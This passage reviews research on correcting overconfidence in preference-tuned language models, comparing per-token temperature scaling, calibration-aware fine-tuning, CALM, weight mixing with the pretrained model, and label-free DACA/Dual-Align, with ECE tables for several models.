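### A temperature for each token

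Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct a policy's calibration after training. A developer takes questions with known answers and picks the temperature at which the policy's probabilities best fit those answers. Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of correction with a temperature of 2.5. In free text, however, the same temperature applies to every token, although most tokens are ordinary words that need little correction and only a few state facts.

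Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, add a small network that reads the policy's hidden state and chooses a temperature for each token. Where the policy's top choice matches the training text, the loss rewards a high probability for that token. Where it doesn't match, the loss pulls the whole distribution towards uniform. They fitted the network on general instructions with answers by GPT-4, then tested it on three unrelated benchmarks. These are the ECE figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023:

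| Correction | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.221 | 0.507 |
| One temperature | 0.270 | 0.187 | 0.492 |
| One temperature per token | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.197 |

This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to new tasks, although the improvement isn't uniform. For Qwen-7B-Chat, ECE on TriviaQA fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. Some of the gain may come from lowering confidence on all answers. On TriviaQA, the Llama model's Brier score improved only from 0.224 with a single temperature to 0.217 with adaptive temperatures. Giving every answer a confidence of 59.2%, the model's overall accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.242.

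### Fine-tuning for calibration

A short round of supervised training can also restore calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the answer letter. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, which they think carries over from pairs of responses to the letters A to D. On new questions from the same sources, their calibration-aware fine-tuning lowered ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07 and slightly raised accuracy.

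Fine-tuning also lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, from between 0.09 and 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.07. But scaling with a single temperature also lowered ECE there for all four models, and did better than fine-tuning on two of them.

A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions, sorts questions into bins by confidence, and pulls the confidence in each bin towards the accuracy there. The Llama model's accuracy on the familiar sources rose from 62% to 83%, but its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was no higher than with the simpler version.

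Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested a larger shift on the same four models. They fitted each correction on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and measured ECE on multiple-choice questions. Their method, CALM, trains the model's weights on correct answers, using a loss with a separate temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary. It sets those temperatures and offsets to maximise the entropy of predictions on held-out questions, which requires no labels. For comparison, the second column shows results for a temperature fitted on multiple-choice questions.

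| Model | Temperature, multiple choice | No correction | Temperature, Alpaca | Calibration-aware fine-tuning, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (Tülu) | 0.022 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.056 | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

A temperature fitted on Alpaca left two of the four models worse calibrated than they were without correction. Together with the ARC-Challenge results, this suggests that a fitted temperature can still work when the subject of the questions changes, but not reliably when their form changes.

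CALM improved the calibration of all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and results for Mistral and Llama varied considerably between runs. A test with free-text answers used PopQA for training and TriviaQA for testing, and took confidence to be how often each answer appeared among several samples. The average calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067, a smaller gain.

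Calibration-aware fine-tuning did far worse in Jin and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. Its ECE was about 0.24 on every model, even when they trained and tested the models on the same kind of multiple-choice questions. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the gap. The method's performance probably depends heavily on training settings, which makes the original figures hard to rely on.

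### Mixing in the pretrained model

Pretrained models are usually well calibrated, so another repair is to move the tuned model's weights part of the way back toward the pretrained ones. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) do this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* without further training or a GPU. Their main method moves the weights along an arc instead of a straight line, but simple averaging also worked.

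The formula for the optimal policy suggests why this might help. If one mixed the two models' log-probabilities instead of their weights, an equal mix would have the same effect as doubling β. As the tuned model's share shrank to zero, the probability of the wrong answer in the Zuma example would fall from 99% back to 40%, which no temperature can achieve. A network's log-probabilities don't depend on its weights this simply, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

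For Llama-3.1-8B, a mix with 70% of the tuned model answered 33.0% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions correctly, more than the pretrained model (31.5%) or the tuned one (29.1%). The mix had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mix with 90% of the tuned model lowered ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 and kept accuracy at 51.0%. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, the best mix was over four points more accurate than the tuned model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

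The best share differs between benchmarks, and a developer can't measure it on questions whose answers aren't known yet. Hu and colleagues report that an equal mix works well as a default across benchmarks, particularly for large models. This default isn't fitted to any set of questions, so it is less exposed to distribution shift than a fitted temperature. But none of these tests varied how far the questions were from the preference data.

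Mixing also undoes some of the gains from post-training. As the pretrained share grew, the models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. The method requires the weights of both models, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves.

### The pretrained model as a reference

A developer can keep the tuned model's weights unchanged and use the pretrained model only to choose a temperature. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, DACA, that does this without labels. DACA runs both models on the same questions and picks the temperature at which the tuned model's confidence matches the pretrained model's.

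DACA fits the temperature only on questions where the pretrained and tuned models agree, because disagreements would distort it. Suppose the pretrained model gives Zuma 60% and Ramaphosa 40%, while the tuned model gives Ramaphosa 95%. Changing the temperature cannot reverse the tuned model's ranking, so the closest it can get to the pretrained model's probabilities is an even split, which requires an infinitely high temperature. Fitting such questions would therefore make the tuned model underconfident, even where post-training had corrected a mistake.

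Discarding the examples where the models disagree wastes data, and post-training may have changed the model most on those examples. Luo and colleagues traced both models' answer probabilities layer by layer. When the models agreed on the answer, their probabilities stayed close throughout, though the tuned model ended up more confident. When they disagreed, the probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

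Dual-Align therefore adds a second target for questions where the tuned and pretrained models disagree. From the layer where the two models split onwards, it measures how evenly support for the final answer is spread over the remaining layers, and picks a temperature that brings the tuned model's spread closer to the pretrained model's. This target gets more weight relative to matching confidence when the split is sharper. The table gives ECE on multiple-choice questions. The last column shows ECE with a temperature fitted using correct answers, where the paper's figures allow a comparison.

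| Model | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | – |

The method needs no labels, so a developer could refit the temperature on users' questions whenever they change, including on subjects with no answer key. That would address the main weakness of temperature scaling in the Alpaca test, but only if the pretrained model is calibrated on the new questions. The method also still uses one temperature for all questions. If a tenth of users' questions were unfamiliar and the rest routine, the routine ones would largely determine the temperature.
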